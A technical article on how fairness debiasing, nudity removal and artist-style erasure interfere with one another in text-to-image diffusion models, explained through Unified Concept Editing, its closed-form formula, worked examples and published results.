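# Conflicts between fairness, content restriction and provenance goals in a single image-generating model

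## The three goals and the places where a model can be changed

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description (the prompt). Such models are now ordinary consumer software. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week. Besides good-looking pictures that match the prompt, developers want the people in the pictures to be more varied than the training data would make them. They also want to keep out sexual, violent and hateful material, and to have some control over whose work the pictures imitate and whether anyone can tell that a machine made them. Because all these goals apply to one system, a change that serves one can weaken another. How that happens depends on how the system turns words into pictures and where in the system the developer makes the change.

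### From prompt to image

Most of the published experiments use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. They usually test Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download and edit. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes how such a model learns. A forward process gradually adds random noise to a training picture until only noise remains. A network then learns to reverse this process by predicting the noise in a noisy picture. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the network predicts.

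Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, break Stable Diffusion into components, which run in this order:

1. A text encoder, usually a model named CLIP, turns the prompt into prompt embeddings: lists of numbers (vectors) that represent its words.
2. The program draws random noise in a compressed format, much smaller than the final picture.
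3. The denoising network predicts the noise, taking the prompt embeddings into account, and the program removes some of it. This step repeats many times.
4. A decoder expands the result into a full-size image.

Bias can enter at the first step, when the encoder processes the prompt. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of debiasing research, gives the example of "doctor". If the encoder places that word close to words for men, the description leans male before the network starts drawing. The network can then amplify this bias. In one experiment the survey cites, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training examples.

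The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each region of the half-finished picture produces a vector $Q$, the query. Each embedding $c$ produces a key $K = cW_K$ and a value $V = cW_V$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of learned weights. The layer then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer compares each region's query with each word's key, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the words' values in those shares. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, only keeps the numbers in a workable range. A region that matches "hat" closely takes in mostly what the model has stored for "hat". Editing $W_K$ or $W_V$ changes what a word contributes to every future image, and many methods do this. But each layer uses the same two matrices for every word, so an edit aimed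 at one word can easily shift others.

Guidance is a further device, and it needs no change to the weights. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, $\Phi(z_t, c)$, and one with an empty prompt, $\Phi(z_t, \varnothing)$, where $z_t$ is the noisy picture at that step. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\Phi} = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr), \quad \alpha > 1$$

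A larger $\alpha$ pushes the image harder towards the prompt. Developers can add their own terms to this sum to steer the image towards or away from other things.

All this applies best to the older Stable Diffusion versions. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) explains that the Stable Diffusion 3 series processes text and image together in a joint attention layer. FLUX, another recent open model, has no separate cross-attention layer either. *EraseAnything++* (2026) concludes that the classic editing methods cannot be transferred directly, though the relation between prompt embeddings and attention remains roughly linear. Edits to the text encoder transfer better. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), using an edited CLIP encoder in FLUX without further training cut nude output by nearly half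 and left the match between images and prompts intact. Many of the methods and figures in this field come from the older design, so exact numbers may not hold for newer models.

### What developers are trying to achieve

Debiasing means changing a model so that prompts naming no gender or ethnicity produce a chosen mix of people. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a photo of a scientist", and women appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures. According to US labour statistics, 48% of scientists are women.

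The studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed use different targets for how a model should represent groups. Some aim for equal shares, some for the shares in workforce or census data, and others only for drawing every group equally well. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the United States, so a model that draws half its nurses as men meets the equal-shares target but is far from the workforce one. The survey finds that researchers rarely defend their choice of target, and that most measure the distance to an ideal without saying how close is close enough. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether a later safety edit has made a model unfair or only changed its results slightly.

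Content restriction is any measure that keeps sexual, violent, hateful or similar material out of the output. For example, a model may produce a clothed figure when asked for a nude one, or a service may refuse the request.

The word "provenance" covers two aims here. The first is style suppression, which stops a model from imitating a named artist. In Kim and Qi's example, a changed model asked for Van Gogh's cypresses should produce a picture that does not resemble his work. The second is output marking, which shows that a machine made the image. OpenAI puts two marks on the images its tools generate. Content Credentials record an image's origin in the file's metadata, which is lost in a screenshot. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the image itself that can survive light edits, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. Style suppression removes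 one of the model's abilities, while output marking adds a signal without changing what the model can do, so there is no reason to expect them to interfere with the other goals in the same way.

### Five places to intervene

Developers can first change a model through its training data. They mostly do this to restrict content, by leaving out unwanted pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the predecessor of Images 2.6, describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful and explicit material in the data. Debiasing could also begin here, but Smith and colleagues note that full retraining often costs too much and that curation alone may leave a model less able to generalise.

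Developers can pursue all three goals by changing the model's weights. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. In a typical recipe from Kim and Qi's survey, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until its noise prediction for "Van Gogh" matches the original model's prediction for "artist". The forget set contains examples of what the model should stop producing, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep producing. Researchers erase nudity and artists' styles this way, and they debias models with closely related techniques. One method, Unified Concept Editing, calculates erasure and debiasing edits to the cross-attention matrices directly, without a training run. Some watermarking schemes used for provenance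 also alter the weights.

During generation, developers can adjust the guidance without changing the model's weights. Safety guidance adds a term that pushes each step away from unwanted content. Debiasing methods also adjust the guidance, steering images back towards a target mix of people when they drift from it. According to Smith and colleagues, many of these methods slow generation because they add calculations at every step.

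Prompt rewriting is used mainly for debiasing. For example, when a user requests a doctor without specifying gender or ethnicity, the system adds "female" or an ethnicity to the prompt before the model receives it, without telling the user. Rewriting can also restrict content, as in systems that use a language model to replace forbidden terms with harmless ones. Some methods adjust the prompt embeddings instead of the words. Smith and colleagues consider rewriting a superficial fix because it leaves the associations inside the model unchanged, but it does work on models whose weights outsiders can't access.

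The last place is the filters, which are separate classifiers that block training images, prompts or finished images. Commercial services rely heavily on them to restrict content. OpenAI checks the request before generation, then any uploaded pictures, then the finished image before the user sees it. Marking also often happens at the end of the pipeline, when metadata is added to the finished file.

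The system card shows that reliance on filters can vary widely with the type of content. OpenAI tested its safety system on prompts written to provoke violations. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, the system blocked 89.1% of the attempts at sexual content, while 10.4% produced a harmless picture and 0.52% got through. For hateful content, the system blocked only 11.9% of the attempts, and 87.7% produced harmless pictures without being blocked. The card has no figures on who appears in the images, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the blocking affects some groups more than others, as it does with some filters.

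### Measures and their weaknesses

Studies of debiasing usually report the share of each group among the people depicted. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations and ran them through DeepFace, a face-analysis program, which labelled 76.4% of them as men.

Everything then depends on the labels, and face classifiers have a poor record. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which commercial systems misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. Newer evidence is mixed. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test on 1,832 generated faces whose race and gender were specified in the prompts. FairFace and CLIP identified race correctly 95–96% of the time and gender more than 99% of the time, while DeepFace scored 88% and 93%.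 But *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found that errors were concentrated among women. DeepFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of generated men but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The generator may have caused some of those errors, since the "correct" answer is just the word in the prompt, and a model asked for an unhappy woman can draw someone who looks like a man. Still, errors in this direction are a problem for Gupta and Brown because they inflate the count of men. They argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain away their result. One reviewer also checked 50 images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

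Most studies also treat gender as binary. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, point out that a generated person has no gender identity that a label could get wrong, only a gender that viewers perceive. They argue that labels of perceived gender can support valid conclusions about how often a model depicts women, if researchers use the labels in aggregate. These labels cannot capture the treatment of transgender and nonbinary people. A study with two labels could not detect an edit that removed every androgynous-looking person from a model's output.

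For content restriction, a common procedure is to run risky prompts and report how often a nudity detector flags the result. The standard detector, NudeNet, looks for exposed body parts and attaches a confidence score to each. A popular prompt set, I2P, contains 4,703 prompts from real users. The resulting rates look comparable from paper to paper, but they are not:

- *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposure as nudity, including feet, armpits and bellies, at a confidence threshold of 0.6.
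- *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the same threshold but counts only buttocks, female breasts and female genitals.
- *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts four explicit labels at 0.7.
- *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 to offset false alarms.

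The choice of which body parts to count can reverse a conclusion about whether an edit reduces nudity. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which studies generators that build a picture scale by scale instead of removing noise, lists NudeNet's detections on I2P by body part. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 711 of the unedited model's 1,042 detections. Unified Concept Editing lowers the total to 646 but raises detections of exposed female breasts from 283 to 303.

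Detectors also make mistakes, so small differences between methods on this measure deserve little trust. *TEA* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 67.90% of a set of images from unedited FLUX, while another safety model flagged 11.50% of the same set. After erasure, some of the images that NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images in which a stricter protocol found no recognisable explicit anatomy. Detectors can miss nudity too. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), one detector found at least one exposed body part in only 68% to 73% of a hand-picked set of nude images.

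A low flag rate also does not show whether the images are useful, since a model that produced an image of a brick wall for every risky prompt would score perfectly. Researchers therefore add the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's vectors for the two. They often report FID as well, a statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower is better.

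To test whether a model has retained the concepts an edit did not target, researchers usually compute the same scores on everyday captions. Averaging these scores can hide spillover, an unintended change to one of those concepts. Kim and Qi give the example of an edit that erases Van Gogh's style but also alters the styles of other Impressionists, and they call such effects under-studied.

Debiasing research has the same gap. Smith and colleagues find no standard benchmark for mitigation methods, and complain that ad hoc metrics hide damage elsewhere. They want future benchmarks to score bias reduction, image quality, adherence to the prompt, generalisation to new concepts and negative side effects. That list doesn't score content restriction or provenance separately, so if a debiasing method weakened a model edit meant to suppress nudity, the damage would be recorded only as a side effect,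 if at all.

### Three kinds of conflict

What a developer can do about a clash between the goals depends on its cause. Sometimes two goals call for incompatible outputs. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of dark-skinned people. Suppose a developer decides that every such prompt should yield equal shares of each ethnicity, and also bans images that tie an ethnic minority to crime. Equal shares require some images of dark-skinned thieves, which a strict reading of the ban forbids. Better engineering cannot resolve this conflict, so someone has to decide which goal takes priority.

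In other cases, a method for one goal accidentally damages another, even though a single model could satisfy both. *Z-Erase* (2026) describes one way this happens in models that pass text and image through one shared stream, where suppressing a word inevitably disturbs the image side too. It reports that applying existing fine-tuning methods to such a model made generation collapse. More precise methods can reduce this kind of damage.

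These two situations can be hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues mention a system that refused the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" under its content policy. If the company meant to bar such pictures, its policy conflicts with fair representation. If the filter blocked a harmless request by mistake, a better filter would remove the conflict.

Finally, a later change can undo an earlier one. *Erased but Recoverable* tests a model from which ESD, a widely used erasure method, had removed nudity. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a handful of photographs, the erasure's failure rate rose from 0.44 to 0.50 on the standard test prompts and from 0.76 to 0.91 under one adversarial attack. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, also rose slightly, from 0.304 to 0.311, so a developer who tracked only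 that score would have seen a small improvement.

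## Editing all three goals into the weights at once

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) tried to erase artists' styles, reduce nudity and debias professions with a single change to a model's weights. They note that earlier work had mostly handled these problems separately. Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), helps explain why the goals interfere with each other, because the interference is visible in the one formula that defines the whole edit. The results are dated, since they describe Stable Diffusion as it was in 2023.

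### TIME, the predecessor

UCE grew out of TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) describe in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. TIME changes the defaults a model uses when a prompt leaves details open. For example, roses come out red, and in the paper's tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4, only 4% of the images for "A photo of a CEO" showed women. The developer supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder lets the words in a prompt influence one another's embeddings, so the embedding of "roses" in the destination prompt already contains some information about the colour blue. TIME edits the cross-attention matrices so that "roses" in the source prompt produces nearly the same key and value as "roses" in the destination prompt.

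Let $c_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th word in the source prompt and $c_i^*$ the embedding of the same word in the destination prompt. Both are columns of numbers here, so the product of matrix and embedding appears as $Wc$ instead of $cW$. With $W^{\text{old}}$ as the original value matrix, TIME picks the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

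The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squared entries of a vector or, with the subscript $F$, a matrix. The first term measures how far the source words still are from their new targets. The second measures how far the matrix has moved from the original, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much that movement counts. The same method applies to the key matrices. Since everything is a sum of squares, setting the derivative to zero gives a closed-form solution for the best $W$, without a training run. Orgad and colleagues edited all 16 cross-attention layers in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

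In 104 test edits by Orgad and colleagues, the edited prompt produced the new attribute 88% of the time, up from 10.5% before editing. But the edits also damaged results for neighbouring prompts. For example, "a cat" should still give an ordinary cat after an edit that turns dogs green. The share of correct images for such prompts fell from 90% to 68%. The usual quality measures showed almost none of this damage. FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88. When the team applied 82 edits at once, only 47% of images for neighbouring prompts stayed correct.

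The debiasing edit moved each profession toward its less common gender ("a female CEO") and relied on $\lambda$ to stop about halfway. Each of the 35 professions needed a separate search for $\lambda$, and the resulting values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. The bias score is the distance between the percentage of women and 50, divided by 50, so 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. Editing one profession at a time lowered the average score from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing them all together with a single $\lambda$ lowered it only to 0.48, because editing one profession also changed others. For example, an edit that produced more women among software developers also produced more women among CEOs. Professions with the same stereotype affected each other most.

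TIME penalizes changes to the matrix equally in every direction, so a developer cannot specifically protect how the model depicts teachers while changing how it depicts doctors.

### One formula with three kinds of target

UCE lets the developer name what should stay the same. The set $E$ contains the embeddings of the concepts to edit, each with a target output $v_i^*$. The set $P$ contains the embeddings of the concepts to preserve. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

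$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The answer is again a closed form:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^*c_i^T + W^{\text{old}}\sum_{c_j\in P} c_jc_j^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c\in E\cup P} cc^T\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here $E\cup P$ means both lists together. The superscript $T$ turns a column into a row, so $c_ic_i^T$ is a square table of numbers, and the exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse. Roughly, the left bracket adds up what every listed embedding should produce, and the right bracket corrects for the overlap between embeddings. If all the embeddings were at right angles to one another, the correction would only rescale each term, and a developer could change each concept without affecting the others.

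The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space, which a short list cannot do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preserved vector along each coordinate axis. If $P$ contains only those axis vectors, weighted by $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME's. UCE thus keeps TIME's general limit on weight changes and adds protection for named concepts.

Only the target depends on the goal:

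| Goal | Example of an edited concept | Target $v_i^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a style | "Kelly McKernan" | $W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of "art" |
| Moderate nudity | "nudity" | $W^{\text{old}}c_0$, where $c_0$ is the embedding of an empty prompt |
| Debias a profession | "doctor" | $W^{\text{old}}(c_i+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p)$ |

After the edit, an artist's name means roughly "art", and "nudity" means roughly nothing. In the debiasing row, $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female" or the names of ethnic groups, and $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_p$ set how strongly each attribute affects the result. $E$ can include a hundred artists, 35 professions and "nudity" at the same time, and a single calculation edits them all.

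### The debiasing loop

Erasure and moderation have fixed targets, but nobody knows in advance which $\alpha$ will make half of a model's doctors women. UCE finds the values by trial:

1. The program generates sample images for every profession in $E$, and CLIP sorts the people in them by attribute.
2. If a profession's shares are all within five percentage points of the desired ones, it moves from $E$ to $P$.
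3. For each remaining profession, the program sets every $\alpha$ in proportion to the gap between the current and the desired share.
4. It recalculates the key and value matrices and starts again, until $E$ is empty.

Each round treats the matrices from the previous round as $W^{\text{old}}$. A finished profession therefore enters the preserve list with its new, balanced output, and later rounds try to hold it there. (The published pseudocode computes the gap as current share minus desired share. With a positive step size this would push a mostly male profession further towards men, so the sign is probably a slip.)

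The preserve list helps. Gandikota and colleagues tested the models on the professions in WinoBias, a standard test set for occupational gender stereotypes. They measured deviation from a 50–50 gender split, using a metric that works like Orgad and colleagues'. The original model averaged 0.67, TIME 0.44, TIME with a preserve list 0.31, and UCE with its loop 0.22.

But this protection does not guarantee that a profession stays balanced. The loop stops generating check images for a profession once it has moved to $P$, so it cannot detect whether later edits push that profession off balance. To leave $E$, every profession had to come within five percentage points of an even split, which means a score of at most 0.10. In the final test, only 10 of the 36 professions listed in the appendix scored 0.10 or better. Counsellors were almost balanced in the original model, at 0.06, but ended at 0.40.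 Later edits may have caused this, though sampling error and differences between the prompts could also have contributed. The choice of prompt can make a large difference. In Orgad and colleagues' unedited model, "A painting of a designer" produced 76% women and "a designer laughing" produced 16%.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example shows where the interference comes from. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to erase the concept $(1,0)$ by sending it to zero, and to preserve $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. Of the two preserved concepts, only $(0.6,0.8)$ overlaps with the erased one, with a component of 0.6 in its direction.

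The target for $(1,0)$ is zero, so the left bracket of the formula contains only the preserved concepts. The right bracket contains all three:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.24\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the blocked concept $(1,0)$ by the new matrix gives $(0.18,0)$, so 18% of it survives. The overlapping concept becomes $(0.30,0.8)$, losing half of its component in the blocked direction. The clean concept becomes $(0.24,1)$, so it now contains some of what the developer wanted to remove.

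The calculation is correct, but the three demands contradict one another, so the formula spreads the error among them. The vector $(0.6,0.8)$ equals $0.6$ times $(1,0)$ plus $0.8$ times $(0,1)$, and a matrix must map it to the same weighted sum of their outputs. If $(1,0)$ goes to zero and $(0,1)$ stays unchanged, $(0.6,0.8)$ has to become $(0,0.8)$.

The example has more constraints than dimensions, which makes a contradiction likely. Real embeddings are much longer. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, put their length at 768 numbers or more, so a few dozen listed concepts could normally all get exactly the outputs the developer chose. Yet trouble remains, and the small example can show why if $(0,1)$ comes off the preserve list. Two demands are left in two dimensions, and this matrix satisfies both perfectly:

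$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix sends $(1,0)$ to zero and returns $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, but it turns the unlisted concept $(0,1)$ into $(0.75,1)$, which is three times as much contamination as before. Because the first component is erased, the second has to supply all of $(0.6,0.8)$, and this changes every other concept with a second component too. The contamination grows as the preserved concept overlaps more with $(1,0)$. If the preserved concept were $(0.96,0.28)$, $(0,1)$ would become about $(3.43,1)$.

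No developer can list everything a model knows. Even for listed concepts, the list protects only the wording it uses, because, as Seo and colleagues note, a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it. The vectors that UCE adds for each coordinate axis limit the damage to unlisted concepts, but, as in the first example, they impose more constraints than the matrix can satisfy.

### The joint experiment

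Gandikota and colleagues combined style erasure, profession debiasing and nudity moderation in one Stable Diffusion model. According to an overview figure in the paper, the edits covered 100 artists and 35 professions. The combined model's average gender deviation was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for debiasing alone and 0.67 for the original model. These scores correspond to average distances of 13.5, 11 and about 34 percentage points from an even gender split.

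Adding the other edits therefore reduced gender balance somewhat, but the joint model kept most of the gain. Nudity moderation seemed to improve. The joint model produced 58% fewer images that the NudeNet detector flagged, compared with 49% fewer for the nudity edit alone and 64% fewer for ESD-u, a version of the fine-tuning method ESD. Gandikota and colleagues don't explain why the joint model did better than the one with only the nudity edit. Perhaps some of the erased artists' names had been adding nudity to the images, or perhaps the larger number of edits moved the model further from its original behaviour.

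The appendix also gives results for five individual professions, on which the joint model did better than it did overall. It beat the debiasing-only model for assistants, analysts and doctors and lost for cooks and workers, with a mean of about 0.09 across the five, against 0.13. Since the overall averages favor the debiasing-only model, the joint model must have done worse on the remaining 30 or so professions, at roughly 0.30 against 0.24. The five rows alone would wrongly suggest that combining the goals improves fairness.

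The joint test has two outcomes, gender balance and nudity, and leaves a lot out:

- There is no measure of whether the 100 artists' styles stayed erased, or of how much other artists' styles changed.
- There is no CLIP score or FID for the joint model, so its general image quality is unknown.
- Ethnic balance has no numbers at all. Gandikota and colleagues judged it by eye in their separate debiasing test, because they considered automatic classification too unreliable.
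- Nobody counted who appears in the pictures that the nudity edit has changed.
- Every comparison is between one goal and all three. Without a model that combines just two, it is impossible to tell whether the artists or the nudity edit caused the loss of gender balance, or whether the loss is more than noise.

A developer would also want to know whether the joint edit survives further training. *Erased but Recoverable* reports that research on UCE and similar methods has paid little attention to this question. The experiment gives decent evidence that one formula can improve gender balance and reduce nudity in the same model, but much weaker evidence that all three goals are compatible, because nobody scored the third.

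### How many artists a model can lose

The separate tests of style erasure do have quality scores. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. Besides the CLIP score and FID, they used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. Here, LPIPS compares the images that the edited and original models make from the same prompt and starting noise, and 0 means no difference.

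| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

These scores come from everyday captions unrelated to the artists. Up to 100 erasures, the model draws different but still good pictures. By 500, it has trouble drawing ordinary scenes. The table has no row between 100 and 500, but the paper's sample images show changes at around 300 erasures in the styles of artists who were on neither list.

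The cause is a little hard to identify because each extra erasure in this test also removes a name from the preserve list. In a second experiment that erased only 10 artists, preserving at least 500 others kept interference with the rest close to zero. The model with 500 erasures also preserved 500 artists but still broke down, so the number of erasures seems to be the main problem. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The formula also suggests a simpler reason. Mapping 500 different embeddings to the single output for "art" removes much of the variation in a space that has only a few hundred dimensions, and everyday captions pass through the same matrices.

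UCE works much better on a few unrelated objects. Gandikota and colleagues tested it on ten object classes, including churches, golf balls and French horns, erasing one class at a time without naming any concepts to preserve. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased class and rose from 78.2% to 79.8% on the other nine. Erasing all ten at once barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions. A church and a golf ball presumably have less in common inside the model than two painters do. A joint edit may therefore be harder, because it has to fit many similar artists and many similar professions into the same matrices. The joint experiment also used 100 artists, the largest number in the table that the model tolerated, and the table's tests included no professions.

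### Compounding biases

Debiasing goals can also conflict with each other. When Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 images for each prompt, 48 showed men for "a black person" and 96 did for "a native american person". An edit that makes a profession more ethnically diverse by adding the embedding of "native american" will therefore tend to add men. Suppose half the lawyers a model generates are women, and a developer edits the model so that a fifth of the lawyers are Native American. If 96% of that fifth are men and the rest stay balanced, 59% of all the lawyers will be men. The edit moves the model closer to its ethnic target but further from its gender target, even though the developer didn't edit gender.

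Ordinary words can have the same effect. The prompt "person" produced 50% men, and "successful person" produced 88%. A developer who has balanced every profession on the list still gets mostly men from "a successful lawyer" if "successful" adds its own bias, and a preserve list of professions does not cover adjectives. Gandikota and colleagues list both effects as limits of UCE and conclude that developers have to consider attributes jointly.

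Later work shows that the problem is common. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) debiased Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 26 occupations using ITI-GEN, a popular debiasing method unrelated to UCE. They targeted eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, body type and clothing. In over 29% of cases, reducing bias in one attribute increased it in another.

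They also offer a way to predict such effects before editing anything. To see what balancing gender would do to age among musicians, their tool BiasConnect generates equal numbers of male and female musicians by naming the gender in the prompt. A question-answering model then labels the ages, and the tool compares the mix with the target. If $w^{\text{init}}$ is the distance between the original age mix and the target, and $w^{\text{after}}$ the distance once gender is balanced, the sensitivity of age to gender is

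$$IS = w^{\text{init}} - w^{\text{after}}$$

Both distances run from 0 to 1, so a negative score means the fix does harm. In one example, adding ethnic diversity to athletes scored −0.40 on gender, because the South Asian athletes were nearly all men. Across occupations, the predictions correlated at 0.65 with the results when Shukla and colleagues applied ITI-GEN, which is good enough to warn a developer but not to replace testing afterwards. The labels are a weak point, because deliberately falsifying 5% of the answers changed the scores by 10%.

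Whether a side effect counts as harm also depends on the target. Shukla and colleagues normally aim for equal shares. By that standard, diversifying programmers' clothing in Kandinsky 2.2, another open image model, improved the clothing score, with an effect of +0.88. When they changed the target to the mix they found in 48 real photographs of programmers, the same intervention made the score worse, with an effect of −0.79.

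### What newer models have changed

UCE depends on a convenience of the older design. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, as Orgad and colleagues observe, the keys and values do not depend on the picture or on the denoising step, so a word has one embedding and one edit covers every image. The joint attention of newer models takes this convenience away. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) gives the formula for FLUX.1 as

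$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{[Q_t\oplus Q_i][K_t\oplus K_i]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_t\oplus V_i]$$

where $t$ stands for text, $i$ for image, and $\oplus$ for joining two lists end to end. The text now takes in information from the half-finished picture as well as the other way round, a point that *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) also makes. By the second layer, the vector for "doctor" depends on the image so far, and the formula no longer has a single fixed $c_i$ to work with. FLUX also adds a second text encoder, T5, to CLIP. Its successor FLUX.2 still uses shared attention, according to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026).

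Researchers have applied UCE to these models anyway, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. The best comparison is in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026). On FLUX.1, UCE cut nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 605 to 173, a drop of 71%, but raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71. The paper's own method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that passes the text on to the image network. It left 153 detections at an FID of 22.78.

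UCE did worse with styles. Kumar and colleagues score style removal by the share of images in which a vision-language model does not recognise the requested style. On FLUX.1 that share was 68% before any editing and 67% after UCE, so on this evidence UCE had almost no effect on styles in that model. It had a real effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the share rose from 38% to 62%.

Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles, all at once or one after another, and UCE's combined score for removal and retention dropped sharply when the edits were made one after another. Each new calculation starts from a matrix that earlier edits have already distorted. A company that debiases its model in spring and erases an artist after a complaint in autumn should therefore expect a worse result than if it had made both edits together.

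Some of UCE's poor results may come from how others use it. *SHIFT* (2026), another study of FLUX.1, erased Van Gogh with a preserve list of three names, Monet, Rembrandt and Warhol. Gandikota and colleagues had found that they needed to preserve hundreds of artists to keep interference low, so such a short list will tend to make UCE look more destructive than it has to be.

The limit of a few hundred artists no longer holds for erasure in general. Seo and colleagues erased 2,072 concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters. They also tested their method on version 3.5. Instead of recalculating a matrix, they train a small neural network that changes the embeddings of the erased concepts and leaves others alone. The network's output for a sum of embeddings doesn't have to equal the sum of its outputs for each one, so it can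 avoid the contradiction in the two-dimensional example. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a closed-form method that can forget up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method before image quality becomes unacceptable.

Other work addresses the soft protection that let UCE's finished professions drift. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) criticises earlier erasure methods for using penalties to encourage preservation when the structure of the edit could enforce it. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for changes to the matrix that have no effect on the preserved concepts. No such change exists in the two-dimensional example, because the two preserved concepts span the whole plane. A developer who insisted on protecting both perfectly could not erase anything. Real models have more dimensions, but each artist, profession or everyday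 object on the preserve list can leave fewer of them free for erasure.

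## How removing sexual content changes who is depicted

A text-to-image model learns from its training pictures how often to draw women. Sexual images on the web show women more often than men, so removing these images also lowers the share of women in the remaining data. The model may then draw fewer women even for prompts unrelated to sexual content. Erasing nudity from a finished model can have the same effect if the developer's examples of nudity mostly show women.

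Suppose a filter removes a fraction $r_w$ of the pictures of women and a fraction $r_m$ of the pictures of men. The ratio of women to men in the data then changes by the factor

$$\frac{1-r_w}{1-r_m}$$

Even a very strict filter preserves the ratio of women to men if it removes the same fraction of the images of each. If it removes 30% of the images of women and 10% of the images of men, an even split becomes 44% women.

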